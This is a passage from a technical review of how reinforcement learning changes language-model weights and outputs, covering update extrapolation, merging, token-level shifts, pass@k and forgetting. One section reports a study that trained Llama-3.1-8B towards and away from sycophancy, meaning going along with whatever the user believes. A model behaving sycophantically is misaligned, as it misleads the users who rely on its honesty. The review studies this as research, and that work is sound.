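Wei and colleagues get a much better fit by tracking one number per weight matrix. Their method, RELEX, finds the strongest direction v₁ in the stack of saved updates, computes the coefficient cₜ = Δₜ·v₁ at each step t, and fits a line to these coefficients. In a 500-step GRPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the fit had an R² above 0.98 for most matrices.

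This is also less impressive than it looks. Suppose every step moves the weights by the same distance in a fresh random direction. With millions of weights, random directions are almost perpendicular, so the inner product of the updates after s and t steps depends only on the steps they share and is proportional to the smaller of s and t. For a path of T steps, the leading coefficient is then a quarter of a sine wave,

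cₜ ∝ sin(πt / 2T)

A line fits this curve with an R² of 0.96. One can also work out what RELEX would predict if it observed the first 75 steps of such a path, and compare that with what Wei and colleagues measured:

| Quantity | Measured | Purely random path |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the leading coefficient | above 0.98 in most matrices | 0.96 |
| Leading direction's share of the variance in the top five | 81% (one matrix) | 84% |
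| Cosine between forecast and real update, step 100 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Cosine between forecast and real update, step 500 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Length of forecast relative to real update, step 100 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Length of forecast relative to real update, step 500 | 2.70 | 2.47 |

By these measures, most of the distance the weights travelled looks like random movement. A model whose weights moved only at random would learn nothing, so there must be some steady drift, but it may account for little of the distance. The main run that Wang and colleagues studied lasted more than twice as long, which gives a weak drift more time to become detectable.

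The forecast for step 500 therefore predicts the weights poorly, yet the model it produces scores as well as the real one. This may be because the forecast contains most of the real update. Its component along that update is about 0.35 × 2.70, or 95% of the update's length. The rest of the forecast is perpendicular to the real update and about two and a half times as long. Either that part hardly changes the outputs, or it changes them in ways that don't affect accuracy on mathematics. Measuring the KL divergence between the forecast and real models would show which.

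### Forecasts from early checkpoints

Wei and colleagues compared RELEX with four other forecasting methods. The best of the four, from Wang and colleagues, draws a line through the weights at two checkpoints and extends it. Another is AlphaRL, which Cai and colleagues built on their finding that the leading direction of an update recovers most of RL's gain. The remaining two stretch the observed update by a fixed factor or extend the logits instead of the weights, and both scored below the two-checkpoint line on average. All five methods saw only the first 15% or 20% of a 500-step run. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests:

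| Model | Steps observed | Before RL | Full RL | RELEX | Two-checkpoint line | AlphaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 75 | 19.1 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 75 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 43.0 | 40.3 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 100 | 30.8 | 47.1 | 46.2 | 43.7 | 41.5 |

RELEX roughly matched full training using a seventh to a fifth of the steps. But these models make most of their gains very early in training. On the MATH benchmark, the 1.5-billion-weight model rose from 48.2% to 71.5% over the full run, and RELEX's forecast for step 100, just past the observed steps, already scored 67.8%. Extending the forecast to step 500 added 3.8 points. For the 4-billion-weight model, the forecast for step 100 achieved 73% of the full gain.

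AlphaRL fits the leading part of each matrix's update against the accuracy of the checkpoints, not against the training step, and then solves for the update that should reach a target accuracy. Cai and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B-Base with three RL algorithms, again averaging over six tests:

| Algorithm | After 40% of training | AlphaRL forecast from 40% | Fully trained | Share of the remaining gain |
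|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 | 99% |
| GRPO | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 | 66% |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 | 47% |

The paper reports a speedup of up to 2.5 times with more than 96% of the trained model's performance. The share of the remaining gain that a forecast recovers is again a stricter measure, and by that measure only the DAPO forecast replaces the last 60% of training. Forecasts from 10% of training recovered 33% to 46% of that gain. The method also sets its target as a fraction of the fully trained model's accuracy, which nobody would know yet in a real forecast.

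Wang and colleagues report the largest gains from alternating between m steps of training and n steps of extending the line without training. With m = 20 and n = 100, a 1.5-billion-weight model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real training steps, compared with 1,100 for ordinary RL, a speedup of 6.1 times. The speedup in reaching 40% was 1.6 times, with m = 100 and n = 100. At equal numbers of real training steps, alternating scored higher than ordinary RL on all three mathematics tests. Averaged over those tests and a code-writing test, the gain was 1.0 to 2.1 points. On the code test alone, alternating scored higher at two training lengths and lower at two.

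Raising the learning rate worked less well than extrapolation. Increasing it from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ reduced accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 32%. A higher rate enlarges the noise in each step before it can cancel out across steps, whereas extrapolation enlarges the sum of many steps.

They also extrapolated the logits of two checkpoints instead of their weights, which requires running both models for every token. This raised the average score from 44.8 to 46.7. They suggest that it avoids the late collapse of ordinary RL, but it didn't on code, where the extrapolated outputs scored 19.8%. That is better than the 17.9% of the late checkpoint they used as a baseline, but well below the 27.1% that ordinary RL had reached after 200 steps.

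### How far ahead a line can reach

On a truly straight path, observing more steps should always give a better forecast. In the RELEX experiments it sometimes gave a worse one. These are forecasts for step 1,000 on the MATH benchmark:

| Model | From 50 steps | From 75 steps | From 100 steps | From 125 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 66.3 | 68.4 | 71.2 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 78.3 | 73.6 | 61.3 | 50.9 |
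| Qwen3-8B-Base | 22.7 | 50.4 | 82.4 | 85.6 |

Wei and colleagues cite forecasting step 1,000 from 50 steps as an example of continued improvement, but all three models scored lower at step 1,000 than at step 500. They conclude that the right observation window depends on the model and needs testing. Finding it requires benchmark scores for many forecasts, but no further training.

The low-rank paths may not be straight. Chen and colleagues fitted a line to the rank-1 updates of the first 10 checkpoints and used it to predict the next 5. On four models, R² was below zero for more than half of the parameters, so the line did worse than a constant equal to the average of the later values. The high values from Wei and colleagues are consistent with this, because they measure how well a line fits the same steps it was fitted to. A line can fit a random path well on those steps and still predict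 new steps badly.

Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the line with a small trained network in their method, NExt. It trains the model with LoRA, extracts rank-1 updates from the saved checkpoints, and trains the network to predict later ones. This reduced computation by about 37.5%, but it is unclear how much of the saving comes from the curved path. When Wei and colleagues replaced the line in RELEX with a neural network, the model predicted for step 500 scored 72.1% instead of 71.6%, while those predicted for steps 100 and 200 did slightly worse. With a cubic curve, the model predicted for step 500 scored 0.1%.

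### Stretching a finished update

All these methods rely on what researchers call task arithmetic, which adds a multiple of an update to the starting weights:

new weights = W + α·ΔW

If training moved a weight from 0.0200 to 0.0204, then α = 0.5 gives 0.0202 and α = 1.5 gives 0.0206. The predicted KL is proportional to α², so at α = 1.5 it is 2.25 times as large as for the original update.

As an update is scaled up, its benefit tends to grow more slowly than its side effects. Suppose that multiplying the update by α gives a benefit of 10α points and a harm of 3α². The trained model, at α = 1, gains 7 points. The gain peaks at 8.3 points when α = 1.67 and falls to 3 points at α = 3. Wang and colleagues found a curve of this shape for the update after 300 training steps, with the peak at about three times the update's original size. How far an update can usefully be extended probably depends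 on how far training has already gone. Shiromani cites an anonymous 2026 submission, *Back to the Weights*, in which the gains peaked 5% beyond the end of training and had faded at 50% beyond it.

Shiromani used two rules to predict which released updates would keep at least half their gain when stretched to α = 1.5, and recorded the predictions in a timestamped repository before running the benchmarks. One rule relied on how far the quadratic KL formula holds. The other predicted that any update smaller than 1% of the weights' norm would keep at least half its gain.

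| Rule | Benchmark | Updates tested | Updates with a gain to keep | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL formula | GSM8K | 17 | 8 | 5 |
| Size below 1% | GSM8K | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Size below 1% | MATH-500 | 21 | 5 | 1 |

Shiromani acknowledges that the results are inconclusive. Most updates could not be counted because the trained model barely beat the starting model or did worse. On MATH-500, ten of the 21 trained models did worse, partly because the test used plain example prompts without a chat format.

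Two large SFT updates to Olmo-3-7B raised GSM8K accuracy from 69% to 80% and 83%, but stretching them lowered it to 40% and 31%. Stretching three small RL-Zero updates to the same model changed accuracy by at most 4 points. However, stretching a small RL update can also lower accuracy sharply. ProRL, a long RL run, had already lowered GSM8K accuracy from 74% to 61%, and stretching its update lowered it further to 33%.

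Stretching an update sometimes damaged the answer format before it damaged the reasoning. SmolLM2-Instruct wrote "The answer is" in 182 of 200 GSM8K answers before stretching and in 20 afterwards. It often still reasoned correctly, but its GSM8K gain disappeared. It kept 71% of its gain on MATH-500, where the scoring looks for a boxed answer. Rounding also causes problems in the smallest updates, where many changes are a single bf16 step and a stretch to one and a half steps has to round to one or two.

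### Dropping most of an update

DARE (drop and rescale) thins an update before merging. It keeps each weight's change with probability p, sets the others to zero and divides the surviving changes by p. With p = 0.1, nine changes in ten are removed and the rest become ten times as large. Shiromani derived how much DARE should disturb the outputs.

Let mᵢ be 1 if the change to weight i survives and 0 if not. The error in that weight is

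eᵢ = (mᵢ/p − 1)·Δᵢ

Its average is zero, because mᵢ is p on average. Its average square is Δᵢ² times

p·(1/p − 1)² + (1 − p)·1 = (1 − p)/p

The choices for different weights are independent, so the products eᵢeⱼ average to zero, and only the diagonal of the Fisher information F matters:

average of eᵀFe = (1 − p)/p · Σᵢ FᵢᵢΔᵢ²

The sum on the right is the sensitivity of the sign-flipped copies of the update. Dividing by the update's own sensitivity, ΔᵀFΔ, therefore brings in its leverage against those copies, ρₛ:

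relative damage ≈ (1 − p) / (p·ρₛ)

This is the KL between the thinned and trained models as a fraction of the KL between the trained and starting models. It assumes the diagonal of F is about the same before and after training.

For the RLVR update of OLMo-2-1B, ρₛ is 474. With p = 0.1, the predicted damage is 0.9/(0.1 × 474), or 1.9%, and Shiromani measured 2.0%. With p = 0.01, which removes 99% of the changes, the predicted damage is 21% and the measured damage is 22%. For a typical SFT update, with ρₛ near 3, the predicted damage at p = 0.1 is 300%, meaning the errors would move the outputs three times as far, in KL, as the training did. The quadratic formula no longer holds for errors that large, but DARE has clearly failed.

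Shiromani tested six released updates, and the measured damage was within a factor of about two of the prediction whenever the predicted damage was below 50%. For the OLMo-2-1B DPO update, the measured damage was 1.75 times the prediction at every p. Training had made the model 1.68 times as sensitive to random changes, so the assumption about F probably explains most of the excess.

Turning the formula around gives the share of changes one has to keep for a tolerated damage ε:

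p = 1 / (1 + ε·ρₛ)

Damage stays below 5% with as little as 4% of the changes in the OLMo-2 RLVR update kept, but an SFT update with ρₛ of 3 needs about 87%. By this derivation, how well an update survives thinning depends on how well its changes work together, not on their size, since multiplying the whole update by a constant leaves ρₛ the same. This differs from the usual explanation, that RL updates survive because their changes are tiny.

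Thinning also lengthens the update, increasing its average squared norm by a factor of 1/p. At p = 0.1, the thinned update is about 3.2 times as long as the original but has almost the same effect. Distance in weight space is evidently a poor guide to whether two RL models behave alike. However, damage here means a change in probabilities on ordinary text, and a rare behaviour could still change even if the average KL is small.

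### What the signs carry

If an RL update gets its effect from coordinated changes to many weights, the signs of the changes should matter more than their exact sizes. Suppose 10,000 weights change, and each change raises the log-probability of an answer by 0.001. Together they raise it by 10. Randomising the signs makes most of the effects cancel, so the total is typically about 0.001 × √10,000, or 0.1, in either direction. Keeping the signs but giving every change the same average size leaves the total near 10, as long as the larger changes weren't on the more important weights.

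If the weight changes in an update follow a bell curve centred on zero, the update has a cosine of √(2/π), or about 0.80, with its one-bit version, which keeps the sign of each change but makes them all the same size. The update's cosine with a copy that has random signs is close to zero.

*One Bit in a Hundred*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2027 cited by Shiromani, tested this on sparse weight edits that change how a model behaves. Randomising the signs of such an edit removed its effect, but reducing every change to one bit preserved it. The submission concerns behavioural edits in general, so it does not show that every RL update would keep its effect when reduced in this way. There is reason to expect that many would, because AdamW gives most weights steps of similar size, so the signs of those steps hold much of the learned information.

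### Merging models trained with RL

Merging combines separately trained models without further training, usually by adding their updates to the shared starting weights:

merged weights = W + α₁·ΔW₁ + α₂·ΔW₂

Setting both multipliers to ½ gives the plain average of the two models. *Sparsity Curse* reports that RL updates are hard to combine, even though they are small and sparse. Its experiment merged two 7-billion-weight RLVR models with several standard methods, including averaging, DARE and TIES, which removes small changes and settles disagreements in sign. Every method gave lower accuracy on GSM8K than the average accuracy of the two original models. When two SFT models were merged, every method gave higher accuracy than their average.

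The comparison slightly favours SFT, because the SFT models were weak at GSM8K to begin with and merging had more room to help. It also rests on only one pair of models for each method. The RL result is still surprising, because if accuracy rose in proportion to α, averaging two models would give about the average of their gains. A lower score means either that the two updates interfere with each other or that half an update brings less than half the gain.

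*Sparsity Curse* attributes the problem to the directions of the updates. In every layer, the updates of two RL models were almost perpendicular. It interprets this as a sign that each run had found its own shortcut. But if most of an RL path is random movement, two runs would be almost perpendicular even if they shared a useful drift. Nearly perpendicular updates can also merge well. The updates from the two SFT runs by Nikolich and colleagues had a cosine of only 0.07, yet the loss at the midpoint between the two models was almost the same as at the models themselves.

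Near-perpendicular updates may be especially a problem for TIES. Where both models changed the same weight, the two changes will have opposite signs about half the time, and TIES discards one of them. This breaks up the coordination that the updates depend on. Discarding changes can't explain why plain averaging also failed, however. The dropping step in DARE is also an unlikely cause, because a single RL update survives it well.

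SAR-Merging, proposed as an alternative to the standard merging methods, uses Fisher information to select which change to keep when two updates overlap, then removes small changes and rescales the rest. It outperformed the standard methods on mathematics and code. However, it evaluates each weight separately, while most of an RL update's effect comes from weights acting together.

Two updates can have a cosine of zero and still interact in their effects on the outputs. In the earlier example of two interacting weights, raising both by 1 gave a sensitivity of 3.8. If one model raises the first weight by 1 and another raises the second by 1, their updates are perpendicular, but applying both gives 3.8 rather than 2, the sum of their separate sensitivities. The extra 1.8 is 2·Δ₁ᵀFΔ₂, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the two updates. Shiromani's method could measure this term for real models, as the covariance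 between the logit changes that the two updates produce. If it were near zero for the models in *Sparsity Curse*, this kind of interference would not explain why they merge badly.

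## Which outputs change, and whether the abilities are new

An RL update affects what a model writes only by changing its next-token probabilities, and it barely changes most of them. *Sparse but Critical* measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. It is 0 when two models make the same prediction and ln 2, about 0.69, when their predictions have no token in common. The paper compared each RL model with its base model at every position in answers the RL model had written to AIME 2024 problems. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for the same base model trained with GRPO.

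Some of these zeros may come from the measurement method. The researchers cut off unlikely tokens before comparing the distributions, as the sampling program does. Suppose they keep only the top 70% of the probability, and the base model gives a token 0.75 where the RL model gives it 0.95. Both shortened distributions then contain only that token, so the divergence is exactly zero. But most positions also stayed nearly unchanged when the researchers used estimates of the full distributions.

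The changes are largest on average at the start of an answer and increase again slightly at the end. They affect function words and words that direct the reasoning more often than they affect numerals and operators.

### Swapping tokens between the two models

To test whether these few positions account for the gain, the researchers generated text with the base model and sampled the next token from the RL model only where the two models diverged by more than a threshold. They also did the reverse. The swap counts exclude cases where both models produced the same token.

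| Test | RL method | Main writer | Tokens swapped per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | GRPO | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024 | GRPO | RL model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | RL model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | GRPO | Base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | above 14% |
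| AIME 2025 | GRPO | RL model | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | below 4% |

With a low enough threshold this has to work, because the mixture then takes every token that could differ from the other model. It is more informative that so few swaps were needed and that accuracy changed steadily with their number. The small number of swaps doesn't measure how much the base model was missing, though, because the program had to consult the RL model at every position to decide where to swap tokens.

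Small shifts at a few dozen positions can add up to a large change in accuracy. If an answer has 30 decisive choices and the model gets each right with probability 0.95, it gets all of them right 21% of the time. Raising the probability per choice to 0.98 increases this to 55%.

The RL model rarely chose a token to which the base model gave a very low probability. Among positions with a divergence above 0.1, the RL model's most likely token was in the base model's top three more than 80% of the time after DAPO and more than 90% after GRPO. After DAPO, about 5% of these most likely tokens had a base-model probability below 0.01. An answer with 200 such positions would contain about ten of them, so they may not be rare per answer. The researchers acknowledge that these tokens may matter for reasoning.

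They also tried giving more weight in training to the tokens whose probabilities were changing most. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on three mathematics tests from 42.5 to 45.1. But giving more weight to the tokens changing least raised it to 44.9, so the experiment is little evidence for favouring the most-changed tokens.

### The sign of the change

A divergence measures how far two predictions differ, but not which model favours a particular token. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magnitude*, which they also released as *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), keep the sign:

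Δlog p = log π_RL(token) − log π_base(token)

Δlog p is positive for tokens that RL made more likely. In this version of the swap, the base model draws each token, and the RL model redraws it only if Δlog p is below a negative threshold. Replacing about 10% of the tokens was enough to match the RL model's performance on AIME 2024. Choosing positions by KL divergence took clearly more replacements, and choosing them by the base model's uncertainty took more still.

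Part of this advantage is arithmetic. Suppose the base model gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the RL model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. A rule based on divergence intervenes every time. The signed rule intervenes only when the base model has drawn B, which is half the time, and replaces B with a draw from the RL model. The overall probability of A is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, which is higher than the RL model's 0.9.

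Huang and colleagues then overshoot on purpose. At selected tokens they sample from

π_new ∝ π_RL · (π_RL/π_base)^γ

which is the logit extrapolation used to forecast later checkpoints, with the base model as the earlier one. With γ = 0.1, the probability of A in the example rises from 0.900 to 0.918. For the 32-billion-weight DAPO model, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 52.5% to 55.3% when the rule applied to 5.2% of tokens, and applying it to 20% added nothing further. The gain is less than one problem in 30, and the method has to run two models. Their proof that some positive γ improves the expected reward assumes a separate adjustable logit for every prompt and answer, which a real language model doesn't have.

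They trace the sparsity of the changes to the gradient. Raising the log-probability of a token y has a gradient of 1 − π(y) on its own logit and −π(v) on the logit of every other token v. The absolute values add up to

2·(1 − π(y))

so a token with probability 0.99 contributes 0.02 and one with probability 0.1 contributes 1.8, before multiplying by the advantage. When they kept the least likely tokens out of the training answers, DAPO learned much less, even with a mild cut-off of 95%. This also makes the answers slightly off-policy, which could do some of the damage. A second experiment avoids that problem by giving unlikely tokens a larger advantage. It raised average accuracy on three tests by 1.6 points for one model and 2.5 for another, and the share of problems solved within 16 tries by 4.5 and 3.3 points.

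### Rewriting or reweighting a behaviour

The same change in outputs could come from a new internal mechanism or from a different use of an old one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, tried to tell these apart for two unwanted behaviours: repetition, in which the model gets stuck in a loop, and sycophancy, in which it goes along with whatever the user believes. They recorded the hidden units of the multi-layer perceptrons on examples with and without the behaviour. A classifier that favours small sets picked out the units that best signalled the behaviour, between 20 and 101 per model. An SVD of these units' activations then gave a few directions, the columns of U, that held 90% of the variation. Roughly, their model of the behaviour is

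P(behaviour) ≈ s( βᵀUᵀφ + τ )

where φ holds the activations of the chosen units, s is the logistic function, and β and τ set how strongly the activations along U produce the behaviour. If training changes U, they call it rewriting. If U stays put while the activations move within it, or β or τ changes, they call it reweighting. They measure the change in U by the overlap between old and new directions, the average squared cosine of the principal angles.

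They trained Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from each behaviour. The overlaps here are averages over the two directions of training:

| Behaviour | Method | Overlap with base model | Behaviour rate, trained towards | Behaviour rate, trained away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | SFT | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Repetition | DPO | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Sycophancy | SFT | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Sycophancy | DPO | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

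Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT mostly rewrites the geometry of a behaviour and reward-based training mostly reweights it. But their reward-based training is DPO, so the result may not carry over to on-policy RL. DPO also hardly steered the behaviour. The model they trained towards repetition repeated itself slightly less than the one they trained away from it. Directions may have stayed in place under DPO only because the training changed little overall. A fair comparison would use SFT and DPO checkpoints that had changed the behaviour equally.

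"Rewriting" may also be too strong a word for SFT. After SFT, the base model's directions were still 81% to 97% as good as the new directions at separating examples with the behaviour from examples without it.

The causal evidence comes from steering. Wang and colleagues amplified the part of the activations x that lies along U,

x′ = x + α·UUᵀ(x − μ)

where μ is the average activation, and repetition increased in all 23 models they tested. This is good evidence that the directions influence repetition. It doesn't show that training changed behaviour by reweighting them. For that, one could set the trained model's activations along U back to the base model's values and check whether the change in behaviour disappears. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the geometry alone does not identify the mechanism, and their measures of reweighting varied with the behaviour and with how they represented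 the activations.

### Pass@k

Most of the dispute over new abilities turns on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is right. If each answer is right with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A with probability 0.2 and problem B with probability 0.02, while the RL model solves A with probability 0.9 and never solves B. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 is 11% for the base model and 45% for the RL model. With nine or more tries per problem, the base model scores higher, and at 256 tries it reaches 99.7% while the RL model stays at 50%. In this example, RL has made the model much more reliable on a single try but has reduced the set of problems it can solve.

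In practice, researchers sample n answers, count the c right ones and compute

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. With one right answer out of four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models did better at small k, and the base models caught up and overtook them at tens or hundreds of tries. The gap widened as training went on. These are scores for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition problems held out from training:

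| GRPO steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps produced over 80% of the gain in pass@1 and barely lowered pass@256. The remaining 300 steps produced the rest of the gain and most of the drop in pass@256.

On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Some correct answers could be lucky guesses, because every AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that the base model could guess without reasoning, and the pattern remained. They also read the reasoning on the hardest solved problems and found at least one sound solution for most of them. The overlap was almost as complete for code, which is nearly impossible to guess. Among the programming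 problems they list, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the RL model solved.

Their evidence that the reasoning was already in the base model is weaker. They computed perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and found that the RL model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the base model's own more likely answers. However, they tested only two problems. Low perplexity also doesn't mean that the base model is likely to produce a particular answer. At a perplexity of 1.2, a 1,000-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹. Any long answer the base model writes is similarly improbable, so its chance of solving a problem depends on how many different wordings lead to the right result, which only sampling can measure.

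A loss of variety explains part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, it did slightly better at large k but still fell short of the base model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the narrowing to problems that the base model rarely solves. If each sample has a 2% chance of being correct, eight samples will all be wrong 85% of the time, so training can settle on a wrong approach before the model samples a right one.

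### Can training extend what a model can solve?

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls, because losses on other problems can outweigh the gains. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts before RL. Some became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 500 has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, so some problems would appear newly solvable by luck, and the paper includes an analysis of this noise.

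They argue that most of RL's effort is wasted as far as pass@256 is concerned. The benefit of a small increase in p is the derivative of pass@k,

k·(1 − p)^(k−1)

which for k = 256 is 256 at p = 0 and practically zero at p = 1/8. A single right answer among eight samples therefore marks a problem as already solved by this measure, but training keeps working on it. From the 5th to the 20th pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Accuracy on the training problems kept climbing while MATH-500 accuracy stayed flat, which is a clearer case of overfitting than the implicit reward overfitting in the rank-1 experiments.

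When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Such training can only make wrong answers less likely, since the samples contain no correct answer to reinforce. The gain could therefore come from spreading probability over more approaches rather than from learning a new one. Their full method, which mostly trains on such problems, was within half a point of the base model's pass@256 on three tests and beat it on AIME 2025, 63.3% to 53.3%, a difference of three problems.

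*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that prolonged RL extends what a model can solve. Longer training alone can't be enough, since in the run by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 fell steadily with more steps. The outcome probably depends on how varied the tasks are and on what keeps the model exploring.

However, coverage doesn't always shrink. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, apparently from the run in which Shiromani found stable leverage. On GSM8K, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still favour the view that RL only brings out existing knowledge, partly because simple classifiers applied to the model's activations got no better at detecting planted reasoning mistakes. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found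 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was absent early in RL and clear by the end, and interprets them as reasoning behaviour that RL built from scratch. But an existing feature can also gain such a link when the model starts using it in a new setting, so neither result settles whether the abilities are new.

Standard benchmarks make it hard to tell whether RL adds new abilities, because many open base models already solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 within 1,024 tries, according to *MATH-Beyond* (2025). The paper therefore collects 181 problems that at least one of the tested open models, with up to 8 billion weights, failed to solve in that many tries. All of the models failed on 41 of them. Consistently solving these problems after RL would be much better evidence of new ability than a gain of a point or two in pass@256 on MATH-500.

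### Random and wrong rewards

Some base models improve even when the rewards are unrelated to the answers. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. These gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo-2 models gained little or got worse.

This is strange, because a random reward has no average gradient. If R is independent of the answer,

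E[(R − b)·∇log π] = E[R − b]·E[∇log π] = 0

since ∇log π averages to zero over the model's own answers. Any consistent improvement has to come from something else in the training procedure. One candidate is clipping, which could favour answers the model already finds likely, such as the code-style reasoning in Qwen's mathematics models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise suggests that clipped updates under random rewards mainly make the model more confident. But *Checking the Checkers* also cites work that finds the clipping bias too small to carry a signal.

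Memorised test problems are another possible explanation. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that rewarding incorrect answers also improved Qwen3-8B but not Llama or OLMo-2. It too suggests memorisation as the cause, although Qwen3-8B showed weaker signs of it.

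Part of the gain may only make up for an artificially low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat format sharply lowers the accuracy of the Qwen base models, so training in that format starts from the lowered accuracy. Chen and colleagues similarly raised their base model's scores by accepting a correct boxed answer anywhere in the text.

The effect depends on the model being trained as well as on the answers it samples. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and one gained more on average. Prompts made entirely of random tokens helped little. A Qwen model's gain on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence of learning unless a run with random rewards serves as a control. By the review's figures, such a control would account for almost three quarters of the gain.

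### From a small update to a new result

RL updates are small and mostly favour tokens that the base model already rated highly, but this doesn't rule out RL teaching a model something new.

Suppose a model can carry out each step of a long proof but has only a 10% chance of moving on to the right next step. A proof with ten such transitions succeeds once in ten billion tries, so pass@k would not detect it at any realistic k. If RL raises the chance at each transition to 90%, the proof succeeds 35% of the time. No token has gone from impossible to likely, and the KL is about 1.8 nats per transition, which averages 0.0035 nats per token over a 5,000-token answer. The change would look small and sparse by every measure in this literature, even though the model could now prove something that was practically out of reach before.

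RL could not teach the model this habit from the ten-step proof alone, because the model would never produce a success to reward. It could do so with easier problems. On problems with two transitions, the base model succeeds 1% of the time, so about one in thirteen groups of eight answers contains a success. Whether the habit would then carry over to longer proofs needs to be tested. Yue and colleagues trained on one fixed set of problems for a few hundred training steps, which doesn't test this well.

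A large update is no proof of new ability either, since much of the movement in SFT may only change style.

Most of the measurements come from fairly short RL runs on open models with at most 32 billion weights. In 2026, far stronger models that had been through RL proved theorems that had been open until then. The models could not have memorised those proofs, so finding them took more than recall. This makes it risky to infer a general limit on RL from the pass@256 of a 7-billion-weight model. However, the proofs do not show how much RL contributed, because the base models were also much stronger and the developers have not released the weights from before and after RL.

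## Forgetting under RL, supervised training and random search

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at things it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. RL is reputed to cause less forgetting than SFT. An obvious possible explanation is that SFT moves the weights further, since released SFT updates are over a hundred times as long as RL updates. However, how much the model's outputs change seems to predict forgetting better than how far its weights move, though it still leaves a lot of the forgetting unexplained.

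### KL on the new task

*RL's Razor* trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO runs used a pass-or-fail reward and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The paper measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. It tried dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping the old scores. GRPO left the old scores nearly unchanged, whereas SFT lowered them more as it improved on the new task. The same pattern appeared in a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model that was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers.

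The SFT answers for mathematics and chemistry came from stronger models, so the training method and the source of the answers changed together. To separate possible causes, the researchers turned to a small image network. It learned to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even label counted as right for an even digit. Forgetting was the loss of an earlier skill, classifying pictures of clothing. With about 500 runs and checkpoints per method, they fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting for each candidate predictor:

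| Change between starting and trained network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(start ‖ trained) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(trained ‖ start) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Activation change | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

Sparsity and rank did not predict forgetting, because the sparsity came from rounding and every method produced full-rank updates. KL fitted forgetting less closely in the language models, with an R² of 0.71.

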